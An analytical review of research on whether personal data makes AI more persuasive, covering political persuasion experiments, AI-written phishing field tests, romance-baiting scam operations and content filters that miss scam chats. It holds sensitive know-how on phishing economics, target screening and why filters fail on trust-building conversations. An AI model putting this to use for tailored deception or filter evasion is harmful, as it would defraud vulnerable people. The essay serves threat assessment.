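The closest evidence on newer models comes from a study of teamwork. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models, as agents in a simulated house. Each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. An agent might have to make sure that a teammate in another room knew a bowl was on the table. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when given one another's private information, so that failures would mostly reflect trouble working out who needed to know what.

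On the harder half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.3 percent of its attempts, although it correctly answered 44.2 percent of questions about what its teammates knew. As in MindGames, agents seem to do well when knowledge is shared but badly when they have to manage it themselves.

However, the scores are low partly because Juneja and colleagues generated new tasks mainly from examples that leading models had already failed. On the easier half, Gemini Pro completed 39.2 percent of tasks but answered only 27.5 percent of the questions, so newer models are not always better at reporting what others know than at acting on it.

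These agents were also mostly trying to help each other. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) did test deception, by having one agent use words, movement, gaze and facial expressions to lead another towards or away from a box of money. The vision-language models tested could not reliably guide or mislead their partners, even when told to consider the partner's beliefs. But none had more than about 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so their failure is weak evidence about the models a well-equipped fraudster could use.

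## How much personal information adds to persuasion

A model that fits its argument to a listener's values may persuade no better than one that gives everybody the same good argument. In MindGames, o3's gain from knowing its targets depended heavily on which games the researchers counted, so answering the question takes larger and simpler experiments. Most such experiments so far have studied political opinions, advertisements or small donations. In these experiments, true information about a person generally helps a little or not at all, and false information can make a message less persuasive.

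### True details, false details and none

The cleanest way to measure how much personal information adds to persuasion is to have one model argue for the same position on the same issue with true details about the listener, with someone else's details, and with none. The model's other instructions also have to match, because if only the personalised version includes an instruction to tailor the arguments shrewdly, that instruction might itself improve the writing.

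A study that doesn't test a generic message can make personalisation look more useful than it is. Suppose outgoing people rate a generic phone advert 6 out of 10, an advert written for outgoing people 6, and one written for shy people 4. A researcher who compares only the two tailored adverts will conclude that matching raises ratings by two points. But the matched advert does no better than the generic one, so an advertiser would gain nothing by learning that a customer was outgoing. The two-point gap arises because the mismatched advert scores below the generic one.

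### The largest experiments

The best evidence comes from three experiments on political persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) and also published in *Science* that year. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, their final ratings were 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of people who had no such conversation.

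Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the person's starting rating and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions.

Another method was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half came with the participant's starting rating and explanation, plus nine other details such as age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. A model trained this way could learn which arguments had worked on which sort of person.

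The last method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The researchers randomized whether the reward model received the personal information when rating the replies.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. It added no more than one point in any experiment. The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

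| Change to the persuader | Points added |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Personal information probably does make a conversation more persuasive, since the margin of error excludes zero, but the gain is only about 5 percent of the effect of an average conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, knowing who the person was and what they thought helped about as much as one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be reliable. When told to focus on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than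 25 claims per conversation, and only 62 percent were accurate.

A small average gain can include large gains for a few people. If personal information added 8.6 points for one person in 20 and nothing for anybody else, the average gain would still be 0.43 points. Those few people matter more to a fraudster, who can make a living by deceiving one target in 20, than to a political campaign, which cares mostly about the average.

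The models may also have had the wrong kind of information. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring political messages to people's demographics, and the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against concluding that AI cannot make personalisation work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and said their result might be a lower bound. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) summarise the psychologists' case that arguments aimed at people's age or sex should not move those who attach little importance to these traits, so a persuader would do better to use their personality or moral values.

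This objection is weaker against the larger experiments, where the models were given the person's view on the issue and the reasons for it. Hardly any information could be more relevant. But the models were not given personality scores, which Matz and Teeny had used in their own research.

### Adverts for different personalities

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four sets of experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first two experiments, GPT-3 wrote iPhone adverts for people at opposite ends of a personality trait. One prompt asked for an advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants saw both adverts and marked which they found more effective on a scale with one advert at each end.

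In the larger of the two studies, which had 471 participants, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the advert written for extraverts by 0.29 standard deviations more. The corresponding figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness to experience, and zero for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

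These experiments had no generic advert, so they measure the difference between a well-matched advert and a badly matched one. As with the invented phone adverts above, the whole difference could come from people disliking the advert meant for someone else. Matz and colleagues sensibly used a two-ended scale so that people's general opinion of iPhones wouldn't affect the score, but this scale cannot show how much a company gains by learning a customer's personality. Preferring one advert to another also doesn't show that someone would buy the phone.

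In a later study, *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people one of four adverts for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 had written one for people high in openness, who rated the product 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else (p = .02). An advert for people high in neuroticism did not work better on them, and their intention to buy was slightly lower than other people's, though this could be chance.

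Here the researchers compared different people reading the same advert. People who are open to new experiences may just like new phones more, however a company advertises them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* deals with this problem better. It covers ten real political adverts that had run on Facebook, each with a score for how much its text should appeal to open people. Its measure of mismatch is the distance between the reader's openness and the advert's:

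mismatch = |reader's openness − advert's openness|,

with both on a standardised scale. The analysis allowed separately for how open the reader was and how open the advert was, so a general fondness for adverts among open people could not produce the result. The match still predicted how persuasive people found an advert. That is decent evidence that personality matters to people's ratings, but the participants were judging the adverts, and the result does not show that anyone changed their mind.

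AI-written adverts can also do well without using any information about their readers. In a second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, 800 people chose between an AI-generated advert and a human-made one that used the same persuasion principle, such as expert authority or popularity with other buyers. They chose the AI-generated advert 59.1 percent of the time, and 63.0 percent when the adverts appealed to authority. The AI-generated adverts had their own pictures, and one of the researchers had picked the best from several versions, so the text alone may not explain the advantage.

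### A debater with six facts

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the most support to worries about personalisation. The researchers assigned each of 900 people a topic and a side to argue, then had them debate another person or GPT-4 live for about ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then measured whether participants had moved towards the opponent's side.

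The table shows how the odds of greater agreement with the opponent compared with a debate between two people without this information.

| Opponent | Without the six facts | With the six facts |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Baseline | −15.7% |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | +81.2% |

Only the figure of 81.2 percent differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain. It compares GPT-4 that had personal information with a human who did not, so it includes the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. The effect of the information alone comes from dividing GPT-4's odds ratio with it (1.812) by its odds ratio without it (1.219). The result is about 1.49, so the six facts raised the odds of higher agreement after debating GPT-4 by about 49 percent (p = .04). For example, if 30 percent of people would have ended up above some level of agreement after debating GPT-4 without the information, about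 39 percent would have done so after debating GPT-4 with it.

That is still a large gain from six facts, but its size is uncertain. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and a p-value of .04 is not strong evidence. The version that received the facts was also told to "astutely use this information to craft arguments that are more likely to persuade". No version had the instruction without true facts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the facts and how much from the instruction.

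In the other three conditions, participants tended to become more convinced of the side they had argued. So GPT-4 with personal information succeeded partly by avoiding this backlash, which is less impressive than converting people. Human debaters with the same six facts did no better than those without them. They may not have had time to work out how to use the facts, or the facts may not have been very useful.

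*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. It does not settle how much personal information adds to persuasion, because only one of the seven, the debate study, tested personalisation.

Other well-known results come from experiments that had no unpersonalised conversations for comparison. Yazan and colleagues give two examples. In research by Costello and colleagues, talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but the chatbot personalised every conversation. When Lin and colleagues looked back over three experiments on political persuasion, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy, but they found no significant difference when they ran a fourth experiment with an unpersonalised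 group.

### Ten cents for charity

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared posts tailored using true information about the reader, posts tailored using false information, and generic posts. Each participant read six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. The tailored posts were aimed at groups defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity, so in the false-information condition a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might see a post meant for an older, right-wing, religious man.

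In the first experiment, with 658 people, true personalisation did not increase donations, and false personalisation reduced them. Comparing only matched and mismatched messages would therefore have wrongly suggested that true personalisation increased donations. The second experiment, with 642 people, did find a gain. The table gives its results, with persuasiveness rated from 1 to 7.

| Post written for | Share of bonus donated per post | Persuasiveness, AI-written | Persuasiveness, human-written |
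|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 11.1% | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| The reader's own group | 13.7% | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| A different group | 11.0% | 4.55 | 4.44 |

Posts for the reader's own group received 2.6 percentage points more of the bonus than generic ones (p = .010), or about a quarter of a cent. All six posts drew on the same ten cents, so some of the money given to a well-matched charity would otherwise have gone to another. The experiment therefore does not show that personalisation would make anyone give more in total.

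It is also unclear whether the AI-written posts contributed to the extra donations. Caffier and colleagues reused the AI-written posts from the first experiment, but replaced the human-written ones with posts by people writing for their own group. The donation figures combine AI-written and human-written posts. Readers rated the AI's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, and rated its mismatched posts clearly lower. The human-written posts may have produced most of the extra donations, although the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much personalisation helped.

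A mismatch between the profile and the reader made GPT-4.5's posts less persuasive but hardly affected the human posts. The model may have followed the profile more literally, for example by filling a post for religious readers with prayer, while the human writers mostly wrote general appeals. If so, the model's closer tailoring made its posts riskier without making them more persuasive to readers who did match the profile.

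### Sounding as if it understands

Some personalisation shows attention to the listener more than it selects a better argument. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 407 people and GPT-5.4. Participants read that an invented city was planning a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It gave everyone the same arguments, but it told some people that it would explain the arguments in terms of their background, and added analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For some it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

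The neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Referring to the person's background made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale (p = .033), and so did warmth (p = .031). An assistant that combined the two was about as persuasive as the neutral one. These differences did not detectably change what people decided. In every group, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

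The analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the flood barrier, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding may have diluted the argument. Once they controlled for length and readability, neither cue had a significant effect by itself. The assistant also personalised clumsily and could not choose a different argument to suit the listener, as a good persuader would. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding personal details to an argument, but weaker evidence on whether it helps to use them to choose the argument.

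Chatbots also write that they understand people they have no information about. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) examined three older language models' replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds and mark the comments that succeed. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Successful human comments rarely did this. They were more likely than unsuccessful ones to offer knowledge or point out something the commenter and poster had in common.

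Across 100 comparisons, raters judged 83 percent of the time that GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a human comment that had actually changed it. But the raters were guessing what would persuade someone else. Their preference was also much the same whether or not the replies offered knowledge as well as trust, so it is unclear what they liked. A phrase that appears in almost every reply cannot reflect anything specific to one person. If such a phrase persuades, it does so as flattery or good manners, and a swindler could use it without knowing anything about the target.

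Two of the prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were closer to real perspective-taking. In one, they told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing, and in the other, to appeal to the person's core moral values. Both did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This may be because a model that uses its first few turns to ask questions has fewer left for facts. Human canvassers have used these techniques with some success, so models may also be bad at them.

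### Heart rate and pupils

Profiles describe what a person is like in general, whereas a headset or a watch can measure how the person's body responds to each sentence. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a chatbot such measurements makes it more persuasive. Twenty-four people each wore a virtual-reality headset for four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. The participants did not learn about this until halfway through.

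People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when the model received sensor data (53 percent), and in 12 of 46 when it did not (26 percent). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003), but with so few people, the odds of moving could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8 times as high with the data. These counts include conversations held after the participants knew about the sensors, so they do not measure the effect of hidden sensing alone.

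The larger problem is that Wei and colleagues gave the model the data together with an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. A model trying to match someone's mood may write differently even if it misreads the mood. When the model had the data and the instruction, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent in the other conversations. Perhaps people found it more convincing because it made more assertions and asked fewer questions.

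A small preliminary test gives some reason to think the signals mattered. Judges compared replies written with and without the signals and the instruction to use them. They recognised adaptation to emotion in 99.6 percent of judgements when the model had both, 15.1 percent when it had only the instruction, and 2.8 percent when it had only the signals. So the signals changed what the model wrote when it was instructed to use them. Nobody checked whether the model had identified people's emotions correctly, and a racing heart can mean anger, interest or discomfort with the headset.

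Researchers could test whether a participant's own heart rate matters by giving the model the same instruction with another participant's heart rate. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, the gain would have come from the instruction or the change of style. Until someone runs this test, the experiment shows that the combination of instruction, style and heart rate data worked on 24 people at one university, but not whether the heart rate data contributed much.

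### What a chatbot learns without a profile

The most serious objection to the figure of 0.43 points is that the models without a profile soon got much of the same information from the conversation. If a man opposes a new tax because his brother runs a small shop, a model given his explanation can use that fact from the start. A model without the explanation can use it once he mentions the shop, probably in his first or second message, and for the rest of the nine minutes the two models have much the same information. On this view, the 0.43 points measure the benefit of having the information earlier, and most of what a model gains from understanding him appears in both groups and cancels out.

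Conversation seems to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. Conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o (41 percent more) and 3.60 points more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (52 percent more). A message cannot respond to personal details that someone mentions, so some of this advantage may come from information the model gains during the conversation.

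The debate with GPT-4 also fits this explanation. Participants argued for a side that the researchers had assigned, so their messages revealed less about their own opinions. GPT-4 wrote its opening argument before it could respond to anything they said, and it could write only one or two sentences at each stage. A profile should be most useful when conversation reveals little, and the largest gain appeared in this debate.

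A conversation also delivers more facts than a 200-word message, but a rough calculation suggests that the extra facts may not explain its whole advantage. At 0.30 points per claim, the model would have to make 10 to 12 more claims in conversation than in the message, and the average conversation across the three experiments contained only 5.6. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may well have made more claims than average, and the 0.30 rate comes from comparing prompts that differed in other ways. Any remaining advantage could also come from something other than understanding the person. People spent much longer on the conversation, and someone who has typed several replies has probably thought harder about the issue than someone who has read a paragraph.

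If the objection were right, personal information should also help more in one-way messages, where the model has no other way to learn about the reader. So far it has not helped much there. In the study by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring political messages to demographics did not make them more persuasive. Tailoring the charity posts raised no extra money in one experiment and a fraction of a cent in the other. But those messages used only broad facts about people. A fairer test would give the writer of a one-way message the reader's own reasons for an opinion, which the models in the large experiments had.

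Short experiments may also miss effects that build up. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people repeatedly discussed relationship problems with a model. Some talked to a version that remembered them or had their survey answers, and they clearly noticed the personalisation. Many changes over time appeared in every group, including the one without personalisation, but the groups differed in how receptive they were to advice and how they shared information. An AI that someone has confided in for several months is in a position more like a romance fraudster's than an AI in a nine-minute political argument is.

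An experiment could separate the effect of adapting to a person from the effect of the arguments themselves. The first group would talk to a chatbot that chooses its arguments based on their replies. Each person in a second group would get the arguments the chatbot had chosen for someone in the first group who started with the same opinion, in the same order and over the same number of turns. The chatbot would briefly and neutrally acknowledge each reply to keep the conversation from sounding absurd. A third group would get the same arguments in one long message, and a fourth would talk to the adaptive chatbot after it had seen a true profile of them.

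| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Borrowed conversation minus one long message | Taking turns, with the same facts |
| Adaptive conversation minus borrowed conversation | What the chatbot learns from this person's replies |
| Adaptive conversation with a profile minus one without | The head start that a profile gives |

The borrowed arguments are ones the chatbot used on other people, so both groups would receive the same number of facts, of the same quality, and only their fit to the listener would differ. The experiment would need thousands of participants because some of these differences may be well under a point.

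If the adaptive chatbot clearly did better than the borrowed conversations, 0.43 points would underestimate how much understanding a listener adds to persuasion, and a chatbot could gain most of that understanding without any stored data. If the two did equally well, the small estimate would hold, and the persuasive power of conversation would come from facts and attention that work on almost anyone.

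## Phishing and long-running scams

Phishing researchers can count how many people click a link, and a click is closer to fraud than a rating on an opinion scale. In a field experiment on about 7,700 university staff, emails that AI models tailored to their recipients drew more clicks than generic ones, though by less than the headline figure suggests. Scams that take weeks are harder to test ethically, so much of what researchers know about them comes from people who have worked in them.

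### One email for the whole group

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The participants gave their university and field of study and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of about 25 and sent them simulated phishing emails.

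| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly reworked | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person checking | 56% |

For the two AI groups, a system searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote them an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. In another 8 percent the system found the right person but little useful information, and in 4 percent it profiled the wrong person.

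The difference between 12 percent for the spam and 54 percent for the AI emails may not come only from knowledge of the target, because the spam also differed in its quality and in what it offered. The experts' email is a better comparison. They wrote a single invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which suited almost any student, and sent it to their whole group of recipients. It did as well as the emails that the AI had built around each person's own work. Knowing that the targets were students or researchers may have been enough to write an equally effective email.

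The groups were too small to settle this. Fourteen of about 26 people clicked on the fully automated emails, so the true rate could be from roughly 35 to 71 percent. The experts may also have been better writers than the AI, in which case the AI might have needed the personal details to do as well. A fifth group, all sent the same AI-written email, would have separated the effect of the details from the effect of the writer. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports results from the same 101 people, so it does not replicate the result.

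### A field test on university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, run as part of the phishing training at a German university. The researchers started with the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. Small AI models wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of these people, mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations. A researcher tailored another 100 emails by hand. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password notice based on the university's earlier training.

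Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0 percent for the AI-tailored emails, 24.2 percent for the hand-tailored ones, 3.7 percent for the generic AI email and 4.1 percent for the generic human one. They conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate.

This overstates the gain, because the groups contained different people. About 86 percent of those who were sent the generic AI email had no public information online. They clicked on it less than half as often as people who did, perhaps partly because some of their accounts were inactive. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. The table compares these people with those who got AI-tailored emails, as a percentage of the emails delivered. (The published 10.0 percent is a percentage of emails sent.)

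| Public information about the person | Tailored by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Middle | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All three groups | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

On this fairer comparison, tailoring raised the click rate by 3.6 percentage points over the generic AI email, an increase of about half. Only 264 of these people received the generic AI email, so the gain could be anywhere from almost zero to about seven points. Compared with both generic emails combined, the gain was 4.5 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

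Some of this gain may have come from the topic of the email. A conference invitation may attract more clicks than a staff survey, even if the sender knows nothing about the recipient. The university's staff had also seen password notices in earlier training. But GPT-4o wrote the generic email and much smaller models wrote the tailored ones, which probably made the gain look smaller. Sending some staff an email tailored to a colleague would have shown how much of the gain depended on the details being true of the recipient.

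The hand-tailored emails suggest that using the information well matters at least as much as having it. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote them, using the same kind of public information as the AI models and spending seven minutes on each person. Of the 99 people who received one, 24 clicked, more than twice the AI rate. The expert did not write a new generic email for comparison, so part of that advantage may be general skill at writing phishing emails. Current leading models would probably come closer to the expert, since the AI models tested had at most 14 billion parameters and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial.

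More information did not help the AI models either. People with the longest profiles clicked on tailored emails about half as often as the others, and hardly more often than they clicked on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, which made the emails less concrete. Their measurements support this only weakly. The typical email reused about 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of those in a shorter one, so emails based on long profiles probably contained at least as many personal words. The cause may instead be that people with a large public presence receive more invitations from strangers and are warier of them.

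The click rates were measured under unusual conditions. The university had warned its staff that phishing tests were coming, which probably lowered the rates. It had also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which raised them, though the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers later ran through it. Nobody measured how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to enter a password.

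### How much detail an email needs

Francia and colleagues varied the amount of personal detail more systematically in their survey of working Americans. Each participant judged about eight emails, for a total of 1,436 ratings. The least detailed emails mentioned only the person's workplace. The second level added a name and job title, the third added job responsibilities, and the fourth added a co-worker and a shared project.

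| Details in the email | Would click | Convincingness, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Name and job title added | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Responsibilities added | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Co-worker and project added | 43.0% | 64.3 |

On average, the odds that someone would choose to click rose by 28 percent with each added level of detail. The increases were uneven, and only the most detailed emails clearly got more clicks than the least detailed ones. Adding job responsibilities, which take some effort to find out, did not raise the click rate. Every email mentioned at least the recipient's workplace, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain over a fully generic message.

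Much of the gain at the fourth level may have depended on the supposed sender. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named person mentioned the participant's co-worker, and 47.3 percent of participants said they would click. The published percentages imply that only about 21 percent said so for the other 58 emails, less than for emails that mentioned only a workplace. The sample of 58 is small, and GPT-4o chose the senders, so other differences between the emails could explain the gap. But the gap fits the SpearSim experiment, in which the supposed sender seemed to matter more than the number of personal details.

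In their comments, participants mentioned the fit between the email and their work 329 times, and about a third of those mentions were negative. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because the job did not involve any. More detail may also put the victim's colleagues at risk, because a security team that gets fewer reports learns about an attack later. Among people who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37 percent at the lowest level of detail to 28 percent at the highest, while more people would just delete it.

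The survey is useful for comparing one level of detail with another, but its 43 percent click rate says little about a real inbox.

### What scam workers ask their victims

In a long-running scam, the fraudster can ask the victim for information instead of searching for it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), examined romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Low-level workers, most of them trafficked, made up 115 of the group, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

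The workers followed detailed scripts for the first conversations. One survivor described having to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, and concentrated on those who seemed lonely and trusting.

Scammers use what they learn about targets to choose whom to court as well as what to say, a use that experiments on persuasion overlook. Choosing well can be profitable even if it persuades nobody. Suppose a gang has 1,000 potential victims, 10 of whom would eventually lose $10,000 each if courted. Courting one person for several weeks costs $200 in labour, so courting everyone would lose the gang $100,000. If the gang first spends $2 per person on a few early questions, it can drop 900 people. Even if those include two of the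 10 who would have paid, the gang makes $58,000.

| | Court everyone | Ask first, then court 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of early questions | $0 | $2,000 |
| Cost of courtship | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Money taken from victims | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Gang's profit | −$100,000 | $58,000 |

The questions turn a large loss into a profit, even though fewer people lose money and no message has become more persuasive. The gain from target knowledge is therefore zero.

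All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI, from late 2024 onwards, reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies from a victim's earlier messages. Those messages give ChatGPT a good deal of information about the victim, so at least some real scams now involve the kind of user model that worries researchers. None of the insiders reported that AI ran a whole scam or the whole trust-building stage. They said that trafficked labour was still cheaper, and that senior staff took over to extract the money.

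### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI system could build trust as well as a person. Volunteers chatted by text with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a friendly, non-romantic version of the scam script. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

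Of the 22 people who finished, 46 percent complied with the AI agent's request and 18 percent with the human's. Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI and reported trusting it more than the human (p = .007), and one called it a very good listener.

The percentages correspond to ten people who complied with the AI agent and four who complied with the human. Everyone faced both requests, so the comparison depends only on people who complied with one partner and refused the other. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI agent, six people complied only with the AI agent, and a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If one of the four refused the AI agent, the figure rises to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. The difference in trust is therefore better established than the difference in compliance.

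The requests also differed in that the AI agent recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their job. A professional scammer with months of practice might have done much better. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out. They gave reasons unrelated to the study, but those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the chats.

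The experiment also does not show that the AI agent won trust by understanding the volunteers. It kept summaries of earlier conversations but sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time. When it apologised for being forgetful, people accepted this. If these lapses did little to reduce trust, prompt, warm and constant attention may have mattered more than an accurate picture of the person. Comparing the agent with a version that had no memory of earlier days would test this.

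The stakes were also lower than in a real scam, since installing a free app is much easier than sending savings to a stranger. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, whereas most real targets never reply. Once told that one of their partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Several had doubted during the week but dropped their doubts after a simple explanation.

### Scams that look like friendship

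Gressel and colleagues then tested three common content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, each covering seven days of contact and growing trust, and human experts checked a sample. The filters did not correctly detect any of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent of the conversations, but always for an innocent remark. In one case, it classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

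Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, detected some kinds of scam more often than others. It flagged 97.6 percent of invented tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money, and 75.6 percent of scams about online purchases. The romance conversations stopped before anyone mentioned an investment, so a single message contained little for the filter to flag. The other two filters mainly detect abusive language and missed every type of scam. Their failure shows that these tools are unsuited to detecting scams, but a system that analyzed the whole conversation might do better.

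An AI company faces the same difficulty when it looks for misuse of its own model. A request to write a kind reply to a lonely widower is usually harmless. In the scams that insiders described, a person in another room handles the money, so the part that makes the conversation criminal may never reach the model.

### When tailoring pays for itself

Even if AI is no better than a human con artist at using what it knows about a victim, it can make the work much cheaper. A fraudster breaks even on a tailored attack when the value of the target equals the cost of the attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose such attacks succeed 1 percent of the time. If each attempt costs $30 in labour, the fraudster profits only from targets worth more than $3,000. If AI reduces the cost to 10 cents, the threshold falls to $10, and it becomes profitable to attack people who previously had too little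 money to justify the labour.

If the fraudster could instead send a generic message for almost nothing, tailoring would have to pay for itself through the extra victims it brings. If the generic message works 0.6 percent of the time, tailoring adds 0.4 percentage points, and the thresholds rise to $7,500 by hand and $25 with AI. If tailoring added nothing, it would not be worth even 10 cents. Cheap tailoring therefore increases harm only if personal information gives some advantage, but a small one is enough.

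The number of messages can then matter more than their quality. With $30,000, a gang could tailor 1,000 messages by hand and find 10 victims. For the same money, it could send 300,000 messages at 10 cents each and find 1,500 victims, even if these messages worked only half as well. The university experiment shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The expert's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, but the expert took nearly 12 hours to get 24 clicks. The AI models' emails got 330 clicks and cost about three cents each.

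Heiding and colleagues calculated the profit from phishing using estimates from their own experiment. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to one. With a click rate of 54 percent, each target brings in about $1.72 on average. An expert who spends half an hour on each email loses about a dollar per target, even at an average Russian wage. The automated system costs about 14 cents per target, including a minute of human time, and makes a profit of about $1.58. After paying an estimated $16,120 to develop the system, a criminal would break even at roughly 10,200 targets.

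These figures rest on weak data. Heiding and colleagues took the 2.35 percent from legitimate online marketing because they had no good data on fraud, and the 54 percent came from volunteers who were expecting emails. With the 10.4 percent click rate from the university, each target would bring in about 33 cents, and the system would need about 84,000 targets to break even. A gang that buys lists of addresses could still reach that many, but the threat would be less alarming.

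Even if AI made messages cheap, the other work in a romance-baiting scam may still limit its size. Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation of about 300 people, where 87 percent of the staff worked on finding victims and building trust, jobs that consist mainly of text conversations. If AI did all of those jobs, the gang would still need people to extract and launder the money. It could either cut its wage bill or look for more victims until the remaining staff had no time for more. Cheaper conversations would also give it less reason to screen people. If a whole courtship cost $2 instead of $200, the gang in the earlier example would do best to court all 1,000 people, including the two victims it used to drop.

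### AI in reported fraud

There is good evidence that criminals use AI, but little evidence of how much money it has helped them steal. The most direct evidence of use is the accounts of insiders, whom the researchers reached mainly through charities and survivor networks, so the accounts may not represent all scam operations. They also describe how people worked but do not compare the gangs' takings before and after adopting ChatGPT.

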